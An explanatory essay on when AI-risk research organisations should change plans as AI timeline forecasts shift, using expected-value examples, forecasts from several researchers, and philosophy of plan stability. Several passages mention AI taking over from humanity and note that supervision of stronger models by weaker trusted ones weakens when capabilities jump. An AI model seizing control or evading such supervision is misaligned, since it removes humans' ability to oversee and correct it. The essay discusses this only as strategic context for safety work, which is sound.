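# When a research organisation should change its plans as expectations about AI timelines shift

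## Plans that depend on when advanced AI arrives

A research organisation that works on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often has staff and money for only one main programme. It might build a new field of research, which takes many years to produce useful results, or it might test and improve the safeguards on models that companies sell today, which helps almost at once. Which option does more good depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. The organisation has to choose without knowing when that will happen, and then decide whether each change in forecasts is a reason to change its plans.

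Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord uses roughly this threshold in *Broad Timelines*, an essay that the research organisation Forethought published in March 2026. His two other markers are AI that could take over from humanity if its goals conflicted with ours, and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. These markers are vague, and the world might pass them years apart. A milestone such as AI that can do 99% of fully remote jobs would be easier to check, but Ord prefers the vaguer threshold because it better matches the date by which a planner's work must have had its effect. Plans that mature after that date are likely to be heavily disrupted.

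An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when transformative AI arrives. The payoff delay of a piece of work is the time from when it starts to when it has an effect. Ord estimates that this delay is about five years for a book, because the author has to plan it, win a contract, write it and wait for the publisher, and the book then takes a year or more to have much influence.

A default plan is the strategy an organisation follows unless it has sufficient reason to reconsider. The threshold for revision is how far the organisation's beliefs must move before it changes that plan. The threshold exists because changing plans has a switching cost, which is the total loss from skills that are no longer useful, staff who leave, half-finished work that is wasted and partners who lose trust.

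### Why a single year misleads

People usually quote a timeline as a single year, which leaves out most of what the forecaster believes. One example is Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project who is well known for arguing that AI will arrive early. Ord reproduces the distribution Kokotajlo held in early 2026 for AI "at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks". It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by that point. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

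These figures all describe the same curve. The peak, or mode, is the single most likely year, and the median is the year by which the chance reaches one half. They differ because AI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive very late, which gives the curve a long right tail. The 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, so even this range of more than two decades had a one in five chance of missing the date. Someone who heard only "2028" would think Kokotajlo expected such AI by then, when he thought it 73% likely to come later.

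Ord also divides the same distribution by American presidential terms. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance to the current term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after that and 24% to all later ones. By his estimate, a plan made only for the most likely term would have about a one-in-three chance of matching when advanced AI arrives.

Ord's own distribution is wider still. Its median is 2038, and its 80% range is 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to the 2120s. Ord gives about a one in five chance that advanced AI arrives within the first five years.

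Ord gives two arguments for holding a distribution this broad. The first is that well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast gives almost no chance that some of them understand the question better. This argument assumes that they are equals on this question, and a forecaster with better evidence could fairly reject that assumption. The second argument, which does not need the assumption, is that most of the experts who disagree have broad distributions themselves. In 2023, Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, each estimated when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions had the same lopsided shape and overlapped considerably.

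Stating a single year in public also does harm. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how superhuman AI might arrive, and many news outlets reported the year in its title as a firm prediction. 2027 was the authors' most likely year when they published it, and their medians were somewhat later. In November 2025 they added a note explaining this and saying that they did not know exactly when such AI would come. Ord expects that if 2027 passes quietly, many people will dismiss the authors and the wider community around them, since most people treat a named year as the point when they may start to complain.

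### Newer forecasts, and what they forecast

The figures in Ord's essay date from March 2026, and Kokotajlo's have changed a great deal since. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's medians for AI on a par with top experts about a year and a half earlier. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The large change came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), where Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They also judged that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The November change came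 mainly from new measurements of the pace of AI research.

Later that month the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Kokotajlo and Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. In March the nearest comparable figure, for the presidential term that ends in January 2029, had been 28%. Erdil gave a chance of about 20%, and his median for full automation was 2040. In a July interview, four months before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast, Ord still gave a median of 2038 and a range from about 3 years to more than 100.

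An institute cannot copy any of these numbers directly into its plans, partly because they are conditional. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company slowing it down. An institute's plans have to allow for a slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of arrival by some date on that condition, and the institute thinks there is a 25% chance of a slowdown long enough to push arrival past the date. The institute's own estimate should be 0.75 × 60%, or 45%.

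The other reason is that forecasters have different events in mind. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people mean when they talk about timelines, including when a system with particular capabilities is developed, when AI affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. The gaps between such events may be long. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) says that many people who worry little about catastrophe expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) very soon but expect AI to take a very long time to transform the real world. Cotra calls AGI a slippery term, and suggests asking how many years of ordinary progress in physical technology, such as batteries and materials, each calendar year would bring once AI could do all the intellectual work in those fields. That is close to the question that matters for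 transformative AI.

The same gap lies behind one objection to the November forecasts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the new measurements concern the automation of AI research. People with long timelines have generally argued that something else will hold AI back after that, such as the difficulty of collecting data in other fields, and the measurements don't test this argument. This is a fair point about what the evidence covers, but it gives no positive reason to expect a long delay. Caution about fast forecasts also has a poor recent record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found most of them too slow.

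### The example institute

This invented example shows how a belief about AI timelines turns into a plan. An institute can run one of two programmes. The foundational programme develops basic theory and trains people to use it, and its benefits take about five years to arrive. The applied programme works on safeguards for current AI systems. The value of each programme depends on whether transformative AI arrives within five years or later. The table gives these values in arbitrary units of good done.

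| Programme | Arrival within five years | Arrival after more than five years |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | 10 | 100 |
| Applied | 70 | 40 |

The foundational programme leaves only a few partial results if AI comes early. The applied programme still does some good if AI comes late, though many of the systems it studied will be out of use by then. The institute now runs the foundational programme and puts 30% on arrival within five years, a somewhat higher chance of early arrival than Ord's one in five. It would lose 12 units by switching to the applied programme. All the institute's numbers are invented, only to show the reasoning, and a real institute would struggle to estimate any of them to within a factor of two.

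To compare the programmes, the institute multiplies each value by the chance of the case in which it applies, and adds the results:

- Foundational: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73
- Applied: 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 70 = 49

The foundational programme's expected value is 24 units higher, so the institute is right to run it. There is still a 30% chance that the institute ends up with 10 units when it could have had 70, but that would not mean the choice was a mistake.

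The example also shows how much planning around a single year can distort the comparison. Suppose an institute with the same payoffs had adopted Kokotajlo's forecast in March 2026, treating his milestone as if it were transformative AI. Using only the median, 2030, it would have counted early arrival as certain and scored the applied programme at 70 and the foundational one at 10. In the full distribution, the chance of arrival within five years was between 50% and 63%, because the median fell within that period and the chance of arrival by January 2033, almost two years after it ended, was 63%. At 55%, the applied programme scores 56.5 and the foundational one 50.5, which reduces the gap from 60 points to 6.

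Splitting the future at five years is a simplification because it treats arrival in six years and arrival in sixty as the same case, but it still accounts for both early and late arrival.

### Beliefs, plans and changes of plan

People arguing about AI timelines often conflate three questions: when advanced AI will arrive, which plan is best given those beliefs, and when a change in belief should change the plan. The second and third questions each depend on something that the question before does not.

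When advanced AI will arrive is a forecasting question, and the answer does not depend on how much the institute likes its foundational programme or how bad an early arrival would be. People do let such considerations influence them. Ord suspects that much of the apparent disagreement about dates arises this way. In his account, those who worry about AI talk about the next few years because arrival then would matter so much, while more conservative voices talk about 10 to 20 years because arrival then is more likely, and both can be describing the same distribution.

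The best plan depends on payoffs as well as probabilities, so organisations with the same beliefs about AI timelines can be right to do different work. Suppose a second institute also puts 30% on early arrival but has weaker theorists, so that its foundational programme would be worth only 60 if AI came late. That programme's expected value is then 45, less than the 49 for applied work, so the second institute should run the applied programme. An institute's beliefs can also change without changing which plan is best. If the example institute raises its estimate of the chance of early arrival from 30% to 40%, the expected value of foundational work falls to 64 and that of applied work rises to 52, so foundational work is still the better choice.

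Whether a change in belief should change the plan also depends on what the organisation is already doing. If further evidence takes the example institute to 55%, applied work becomes the better programme, worth 56.5 against 50.5 for foundational work. But switching would lose the institute 12 units and gain it only 6, so it should continue its foundational work, at least until its beliefs move further. A newly founded institute with the same beliefs and payoffs should choose the applied programme, because it has no existing work to abandon.

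## Which arrival dates a plan should serve

An organisation can be right to plan for an arrival date it thinks unlikely. It should weight each date by its probability multiplied by the organisation's leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if transformative AI arrives then. Suppose an organisation puts 20% on arrival within three years and 80% on later arrival, but its work would do six times as much good in the early case. Early arrival then has a weight of 0.2 × 6, or 1.2, and late arrival has a weight of 0.8. The organisation should prepare for early arrival, even though it thinks late arrival is more likely.

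Trevor Levin applies this method to a career decision in a 2026 essay for Multiplier. Someone can either start a policy job in January 2027 or first take a two-year master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from graduation until the end of 2036. Levin considers when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. Following the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he places 15% of their importance before 2029, 45% from 2029 to 2036 and 40% after that. On these weights, the student loses 15 points by missing two years of work and gains 18 (40% of 45) by being more effective afterwards, so they should take the degree.

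Levin then adjusts for leverage by tripling the weight on the years before 2029, dividing the weight on the years after 2036 by three, and rescaling the total to 100%. The early years now hold 44% of the weight, so the degree loses 44 points and gains only 17. The multiplier of three is a rough guess, which Levin adapted from a 2024 survey on a slightly different question, and he acknowledges it may be totally wrong. But any multiplier above 1.2 on the early years makes the degree the worse choice.

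### The case for early dates

If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to prepare, so each person who does prepare will matter more. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2015) turned this argument into a formula in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. He assumed that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of total effort adds about the same amount to the chance of solving it. An extra hour of work is then worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive a tenth of the effort.

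Cotton-Barratt compared work for "soon" (roughly human-level AI within 20 years) with work for "later" (20 to 70 years away):

value of soon work ÷ value of later work = p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work will be, and r is the total effort the problem will receive before the deadline. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. Their medians gave 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3. Extra work for early arrival was therefore about three times as valuable as extra work for late arrival, although these researchers thought early arrival less than a quarter as likely. Individual answers for the ratio of total effort ranged from 1.4 to 30, and Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's might reverse the result.

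The argument also depends on what other people are already doing. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, agrees that governments and universities do too little to prepare for early arrival. He suspects that this is not true of specialists in AI risk, and that some of them are betting on early arrival rather than just hedging against it. An organisation that would join those specialists should count their effort before it concludes that preparation for early arrival is neglected.

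Early arrival is also easier to plan for. Levin points out that if AI comes soon, we probably already know which companies and countries will build it, which techniques they will use and which politicians will be in office. Ord described the difficulty of planning for distant dates, which he called nearsightedness, in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Specific research done decades ahead could have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, because it might address the wrong risk or duplicate what others would have done anyway. But money, political influence and trained people keep most of their value when the details turn out differently. Nearsightedness is therefore a good reason not to do detailed research for a distant date, but a much weaker one against building general capacity for it.

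Third, early arrival is probably more dangerous, as William MacAskill and Mia Taylor argue in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They expect AI that arrives early to improve faster afterwards, which leaves institutions less time to react. Many proposed safeguards also use weaker, trusted models to supervise stronger ones, and these safeguards work less well when capabilities jump. MacAskill and Taylor see one advantage in early arrival. Current models gain a deep understanding of human values from human writing, and AI built by a later method might lack it.

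But higher risk does not always mean higher leverage. In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney notes that which dates to plan for depends on how pessimistic someone is. If catastrophe is unlikely overall, most of the danger may lie in unusually early arrival, so an organisation that wants to prevent catastrophe should work on that case. If early arrival would almost certainly end badly whatever anyone did, the organisation should plan for later dates, when its work has some chance of success.

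Delaney's last argument for planning around early dates is that it keeps options open. An organisation that prepares for early arrival can make a new plan if it turns out to have more time, but one that prepares for late arrival cannot get the lost years back if AI comes early. He makes an exception for work such as building a community, which nobody can rush at the end. Forethought similarly argues that research for early arrival trains people who can move on to other problems, but that some long-term work loses value if nobody starts it now.

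### The case for late dates

More time allows an organisation and its allies to grow. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, its resources would grow two- to sixfold over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have since joined.

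Cotton-Barratt built a second model to capture this effect. In it, work attracts more work, so an effort that raises the total by 1% today still leaves it 1% higher at the deadline. The formula therefore uses the amount of work each problem has received so far instead of the final total. The median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much, which gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66. This makes work for later arrival about one and a half times as valuable as work for earlier arrival. Cotton-Barratt made the two models err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, so an unusually good opportunity for one date will often beat an ordinary opportunity for the other. An organisation's particular skills may therefore matter more than the general argument about dates.

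Growth helps an organisation less when others are growing too. By 2035, governments and large philanthropists may be spending heavily on AI risk, and the best opportunities may be taken. People who work on AI safety today also have influence through their close ties to the leading companies. MacAskill and Taylor expect that influence to shrink if a government takes over AI development or if Chinese companies take the lead, and both are more likely on longer timelines.

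Some work also has to happen in sequence, however many people are available. In 2014, Ord compared such work to building a skyscraper, where each storey has to wait for the one below. He was less certain of this effect than of the others he described, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Delaney suggests that some international agreements may need this kind of long preparation.

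Slow research may also keep some of its value if AI arrives before anyone finishes it. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 essay, argues that capable AI systems could take up an incomplete research agenda, and would do so more reliably if people had already made progress on it. If so, the example institute may be too pessimistic in giving its foundational programme only 10 units when AI arrives early. But the argument holds only if there is a period when AI can do the research and people still control what it works on, and a very fast transition might not leave one.

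The political case for late dates is less clear, because politics is harder to predict further ahead. Delaney says that someone who thinks the Trump administration will not listen to proposals for AI safety rules has a reason to plan for AI arriving under a later government. Ord adds that by 2035 AI may have caused double-digit unemployment, which could make the public willing to accept rules that seem out of reach today. But he fears that people who warn about AI will have lost credibility by then, after so many years without the changes they talked about.

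Delaney thinks the reasons for focusing on early dates are slightly stronger overall, and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile of one's timeline, the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance of arrival. For the example institute, that date is exactly five years away. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic, since in theory every date should count in proportion to its probability and leverage. He also thinks people at AI companies should focus on earlier dates than high-school students should, even if they all have the same timeline.

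### What it is worth to prevent a takeover

MacAskill and Taylor raise a consideration they think others have neglected. Preventing AI from taking over is worth more if the future that follows is good, and how good it is likely to be may depend on when AI arrives. They compared cases in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each case, they estimated the chance of a nearly best possible future, assuming AI does not take over, by multiplying four probabilities. Each probability assumes that things have gone well in the rows above it.

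| Chance of each good outcome | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 80.1% | 86.5% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 98.5% | 97% |
| Enough power goes to people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 16% | 19.5% |
| People reflect well and settle their differences | 50% | 55% | 34.5% | 41.6% |
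| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.044 | 0.068 |

By Taylor's figures, a future without AI takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and by MacAskill's, it is worth 54% more. A team that could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore prefer to work on the 2027 case only if it could cut the risk there by about 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 on MacAskill's. These thresholds treat the two cases as equally likely, so a team that thought the 2027 case half as likely as the 2035 case would have to double them.

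The estimates are fragile. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two probabilities, which are also the hardest to judge. Taylor calls these numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure of the last one. If MacAskill had used the same value for it in both years, his 54% would have fallen to about 30%. Both say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the 2027 case first. They had expected longer timelines to come out best, but both rated the 2045 case well below the 2035 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then. They think the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future is more important than any of the numbers.

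They advise experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start at once to focus on early arrival, because skilled people will be scarce in that case and could plausibly reduce the risk by more than the threshold. They advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects could not make good use of tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2027. A slower transition might also give funders a long period to pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research and remain under human control.

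The third group works on improving the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI. This work only matters if AI does not take over. MacAskill and Taylor think AI is less likely to take over if it arrives late, so they tentatively suggest that this group plan for AI to arrive in about 2045.

This advice dates from January 2026. By December 2026, an arrival in 2027 was at most 13 months away, so only work that would bring benefits in less than about a year could still help in that case.

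### Spreading effort across dates

These differences are one reason for a field to have some groups prepare for early arrival and others for late. Diminishing returns are another. The first few teams preparing for a neglected arrival date can take the best opportunities, while the fiftieth team preparing for a popular one adds much less.

Ord thinks that specialists in AI risk probably undervalue work that takes five years or more. His example is a book that takes five years to pay off. He sees a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have without that risk. It is still the better choice if, ignoring that risk, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick alternative. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after they account for AI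 timelines, because the best option is often several times better than the next one.

The strength of this argument depends on the timeline. Someone who saw a 55% chance of arrival within five years would expect only 45% of the book's value, so the book would have to be more than 2.2 times as good as the alternative to be the better choice. Ord also accepts that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late.

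Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should still focus on early arrival. He agrees that timelines should be broad, but he thinks early arrival is more likely than Ord does. According to Levin, Greenblatt gives about a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and 50% by March 2031. He also thinks work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. The two therefore disagree about how useful each kind of work is as well as about dates, so a better forecast would resolve only part of their disagreement.

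Nobody seems to have measured how the field divides its effort between early and late arrival dates. Ord suspects that it leans too far towards early dates, while Levin doubts that the division is far from the one his own weights imply. Delaney suggests measuring it. Until someone does, an organisation has to rely on impressions to judge which dates other groups have left uncovered. A funder can hedge by supporting several kinds of work at once. An organisation with one main programme can't hedge much by itself, but it can look for the gap in the field's portfolio that it is best able to fill.

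### When to spend money and effort

An organisation also has to decide how quickly to use its resources. In 2014 Ord recommended spending the following decade mainly on choosing a direction, improving skills and attracting people, and leaving most research on specific risks until later. The expert surveys he relied on had medians of 2040 and 2050 for roughly human-level AI, which left 25 to 35 years. That decade is over, and many forecasters now expect such AI much sooner. So even someone who accepts his 2014 reasoning should now put more into direct work.

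Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled the same choice mathematically for a single funder. Each year the funder can save money, pay for research or buy influence over AI developers. The chance of a good outcome follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly with the first efforts, quickly with the middle ones and slowly again with the last. They concluded that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases as much as 35%. They estimated that funders were actually spending 3% or less.

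The best spending rate depended on the difficulty of the problem as well as the date. With a median AGI date of 2030, the best rate was about 35% a year for a hard problem and 25% for an easy one. The order reversed when the median was 2050, because a funder facing a harder problem had time to save until it could reach the steep part of the curve.

In some versions of the model, the funder did best by preparing for arrival dates it thought unlikely. A funder whose median estimate for AGI was 2050 could be right to spend heavily at once if research was a poor substitute for influence and influence either faded quickly or soon became expensive. A funder that expected AGI soon was rarely right to save its money in case AGI arrived late.

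The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook admits he thought about some of them for only five minutes. It also leaves out most of the research that other people would do anyway, which he and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a different model, in which the best spending rate never rises above 5% a year, even if AGI comes early. In both models, the best rate is higher when timelines are shorter, but their highest rates differ by a factor of seven.

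### When a new forecast matters, and when it doesn't

Two months later, Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used the first model to test how much a funder gains by changing its plan when its timeline changes. He combined an early forecast with a median of 2027 and a later one with a median of 2039. When the funder's confidence in the early forecast changed by less than 10 percentage points, a new spending plan brought little or no benefit. Even a move between 40% and 60%, which shifts the combined median by about two years, made very little difference. When the funder went from near certainty in one forecast to near certainty in the other, the new plan was roughly 20% to 40% better than the old one. The plan for a mixed forecast is already a compromise between early and late arrival, so it still works fairly well when the mixture changes.

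Even a much larger move in the median may not change the chance of arrival by the dates that a decision depends on. Suppose news about computer chip supply brings the example institute's median forward from 2045 to 2036 but leaves its chance of arrival within five years at 30%. The comparison between its two programmes does not change.

A change in leverage can require a new plan even when the timeline stays the same. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, an essay from January 2025, treated the change of government in the United States as a reason for people working on AI risk to reconsider their plans. It warned against alienating the Democrats, who had just lost power, because they could still matter a great deal unless AI arrived extremely soon. A group planning for 2026 therefore had less reason to court them than a group planning for 2035.

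Suppose a new government closed the university programmes through which the example institute trains people, reducing the value of its foundational programme in the late case from 100 to 40. The foundational programme's expected value would fall from 73 to 31, compared with 49 for applied work. The institute should then switch to applied work, because the gain of 18 exceeds the switching cost of 12, even though its timeline has not changed.

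A loss of money can have a similar effect. In October 2022, Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism community had about $32 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed the following month. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder with much less money should spend a smaller share of it each year, regardless of when it expects AGI to arrive.

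## Why keep a default plan

An organisation will probably achieve more if it chooses a plan and mostly leaves the question alone than if it works out each morning which plan looks best and follows that one. This is true even though the best plan depends on probabilities, payoffs, leverage and money, which all keep changing, and an organisation that reconsidered daily would never knowingly follow an inferior plan.

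### The argument for stability

The first of the argument's four premises is that deliberation takes time. The people best able to compare two research programmes are usually the people who should be running one of them. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers tackling pressing global problems, announced that it would concentrate on AGI. When it posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum (80,000 Hours, 2025), Chana Messinger, who had recently joined its staff, wrote that the organisation had been discussing the change for more than a year. No organisation could deliberate that thoroughly every month.

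The second premise is that other people rely on the plan. Student groups had been sending participants in their introductory courses to 80,000 Hours for individual career advice. After the announcement, an organiser at the University of Chicago said the group would probably stop doing this and would have to find advice elsewhere. 80,000 Hours kept its general career guide online and its staff suggested other advisers, but the student groups had to make the new arrangements. An organisation can easily underestimate this kind of work because other people have to do it.

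Third, some work produces results only if people keep at it. The example institute would never see the benefits of its foundational programme if it changed course every two years. Doubt about the future can cause some of the same harm even if the plan never changes. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) says that a long period under interim leaders after the collapse of FTX made it harder to form ambitious, long-term plans.

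The fourth premise is that evidence about AI is noisy. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (January 2026), Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that expected dates moved closer after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then further away in the second half of 2025. Over that year, the forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting site, went from July 2031 to November 2033.

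Opinion had already turned again by the time the episode came out. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded that July, Wiblin (2026) calls the earlier episode perhaps the worst-timed thing he has ever published. Over December, programmers had discovered that AI agents could now complete substantial projects. Wiblin also partly withdrew his argument that AI was becoming too expensive to use on long tasks, because a new analysis put its cost at about 3% of a human's. Yet all the evidence of 2026 so far had led him to expect AGI only about a year sooner. His preferred measure of progress, an index of about 40 benchmarks, had been rising at about the same fast rate since September 2024.

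An organisation that changed its plans whenever the general mood about AI timelines shifted would have done so three times in about 18 months. If the example institute's estimate of the chance of early arrival kept moving between 45% and 55%, the better programme would change each time, and each switch would lose twice as much as it could gain.

Together, the premises support choosing a plan and reconsidering it only for a good reason. They matter less for organisations that can change direction easily. Two people with a few months' money and no partners can do so in an afternoon, so they should reconsider more often than an institute with fifty staff and a dozen doctoral students. The fourth premise also depends partly on people's tendency to overreact to news. Someone who gave each piece of news the weight it deserved would not overreact, but could still lose a lot by switching too often.

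A stable organisation reconsiders its plan only when something important changes, whereas a stubborn one doesn't reconsider it even then. So outsiders can't tell them apart until such a change happens.

A default plan is also less binding than a promise. If an institute promises a doctoral student three years' salary, the student is entitled to the money even if the institute later finds a better use for it. Nobody is entitled to have a default plan kept, though people who have relied on one may deserve some warning before it changes. One forum commenter accepted that 80,000 Hours was free to change course but would have liked more notice.

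### Bratman on plans

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of why plans should be stable. He argued that an intention, unlike a desire, settles what to do. Suppose the example institute decides to hold a summer school in July. It now has to find a venue and teachers, and it can turn down a July conference without reopening the decision. Its teachers can also book their travel. The decision is only useful in these ways if everyone can normally treat it as final.

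Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, defines stability as an intention's rational resistance to reconsideration. He argues that people need this stability because they have limited resources for thinking and need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. If neither were true, they would have much less use for plans.

Bratman's book distinguishes three ways of keeping a plan. Out of habit, someone may not think of reopening it. They may apply a general policy, such as reviewing the organisation's direction every January. Or they may stop and consider whether to reopen this particular plan now. Stopping to consider takes some of the time the plan was supposed to save, so people have to rely mostly on habits and policies.

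Bratman judges a habit that sometimes gives the wrong result at two levels. He first asks whether the habit serves the person well over the long run, and then judges a particular decision by whether it followed from a good habit. Suppose the institute reviews its direction each January and misses an opportunity that appears in March and is gone by June. It may still have acted reasonably, if a habit of looking for such opportunities all year would have done more harm than good.

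A familiar objection to theories of this kind, from the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, is that someone who follows a rule despite seeing that breaking it would do more good seems to be worshipping the rule. Bratman tries to avoid this objection by limiting his two-level theory to cases in which people leave a plan alone without deliberating about it. The theory does not require people to keep a plan after they have deliberated and found a better one.

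For an organisation, this means that stability is mainly a reason not to reconsider its plan. Once it has reconsidered and compared the options, including the downsides of changing, it should choose the best one.

Bratman's theory leaves open which events should lead someone to reconsider. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, proposes that an agent should do so whenever a conflicting option looks valuable enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no effort. If a funder offered to triple the example institute's budget for applied work, the institute could see at once that the offer deserved a closer look, without recalculating the value of both programmes. But some important changes take more effort to detect, such as a gradual fall in the usefulness of the institute's own research.

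### Resolutions, and the charge of irrationality

Another philosopher, Richard Holton, extended this account to resolutions, most fully in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009). A resolution is an intention that someone forms partly to withstand temptations they expect to feel later. For example, someone may resolve to run each morning, knowing they will be tempted to stay in bed. Holton argues that weakness of will is giving up resolutions too readily, rather than acting against one's own judgement, as the more traditional view holds. He points out that temptation often changes the judgement first, so someone who stays in bed may sincerely believe that today is a good day to rest.

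Research organisations can expect something similar. The director of the example institute can predict that each impressive new AI model will make applied work feel urgent for a few weeks. The institute might therefore resolve not to review its direction because of a model release alone. The director learns little from a feeling they predicted. But the institute could still review its direction for other reasons. Holton accepts that people should reconsider a resolution when circumstances have changed so much that it no longer serves its purpose. If a new model could do most of the institute's theoretical research by itself, the institute would have to reconsider its direction.

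Many philosophers find this suspicious. Suppose the director now judges that applied work would be better. Continuing with foundational work would then mean acting against that judgement, which is a standard example of irrationality. The earlier decision also cannot make foundational work better just by having happened. If it could, people could give themselves a reason to do anything by deciding to do it, a problem Bratman also discussed in his 1987 book.

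Holton replies that having a thought is different from reopening a question. The director can notice that applied work looks attractive without properly comparing the programmes, and so may never reach a settled judgement that the institute is on the wrong path. A second reply is that "better" may mean better for an organisation starting from nothing, which the example institute is not.

An organisation could also distrust its new judgement, since a decision that took a year of discussion may be more reliable than an opinion formed a few days after startling news. But the newer opinion is based on more evidence, so this argument holds only for a short time, or where the organisation can say what is wrong with its current thinking.

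These replies show that it can be rational to leave a question closed. But they don't show that it is rational to keep a plan after a careful review has found one that is better even after counting what would be lost by switching. In that case the objection seems to me unanswerable, and the organisation should change its plan.

### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

Computer scientists who built artificial agents based on Bratman's theory faced the same problem, but they could study it with experiments. Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated grid, described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), in which they could adjust both the agent and its surroundings. They hypothesised that the best strategy for reconsidering plans would depend largely on the surroundings.

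Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, ran a simplified version. Holes appeared at random on the grid and later vanished, and the agent scored points by reaching them in time. It could see the whole grid perfectly and planned a route to only one hole at a time. Its effectiveness was the points it scored divided by the total value of the holes that had appeared. Kinny and Georgeff sped up the world's clock relative to the agent's to make the world change faster, and varied how long the agent took to plan.

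The main comparison was between bold agents, which carried out their whole plan before thinking again, and cautious agents, which reconsidered at every opportunity. When the world changed slowly, the bold agents did better because the cautious ones spent time planning that they could have spent moving. But when it changed quickly, bold agents kept heading for holes that no longer existed and missed new ones nearby, so cautious agents could overtake them. The case for frequent reconsideration also grew weaker as each round of planning took longer.

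Kinny and Georgeff also tested bold agents that reconsidered when a relevant event occurred, such as the hole they were heading for disappearing or a nearer one appearing. These agents did better than ones that followed their plans blindly. They avoided most of the effort of constant planning but still noticed the changes most likely to make their plans useless. Other researchers later repeated and extended the experiments, and found that the value of commitment depended strongly on the environment.

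The general trade-off applies to organisations as well, and a simple formula shows how it works. Suppose each review costs c, events that make the plan wrong happen at an average rate of λ per year, and a wrong plan loses d per year until a review catches it. If the organisation reviews its plan every T years, an error will last about T/2 years before anyone notices it. The yearly cost is then roughly c/T + λdT/2, which is lowest when

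T = √(2c/λd)

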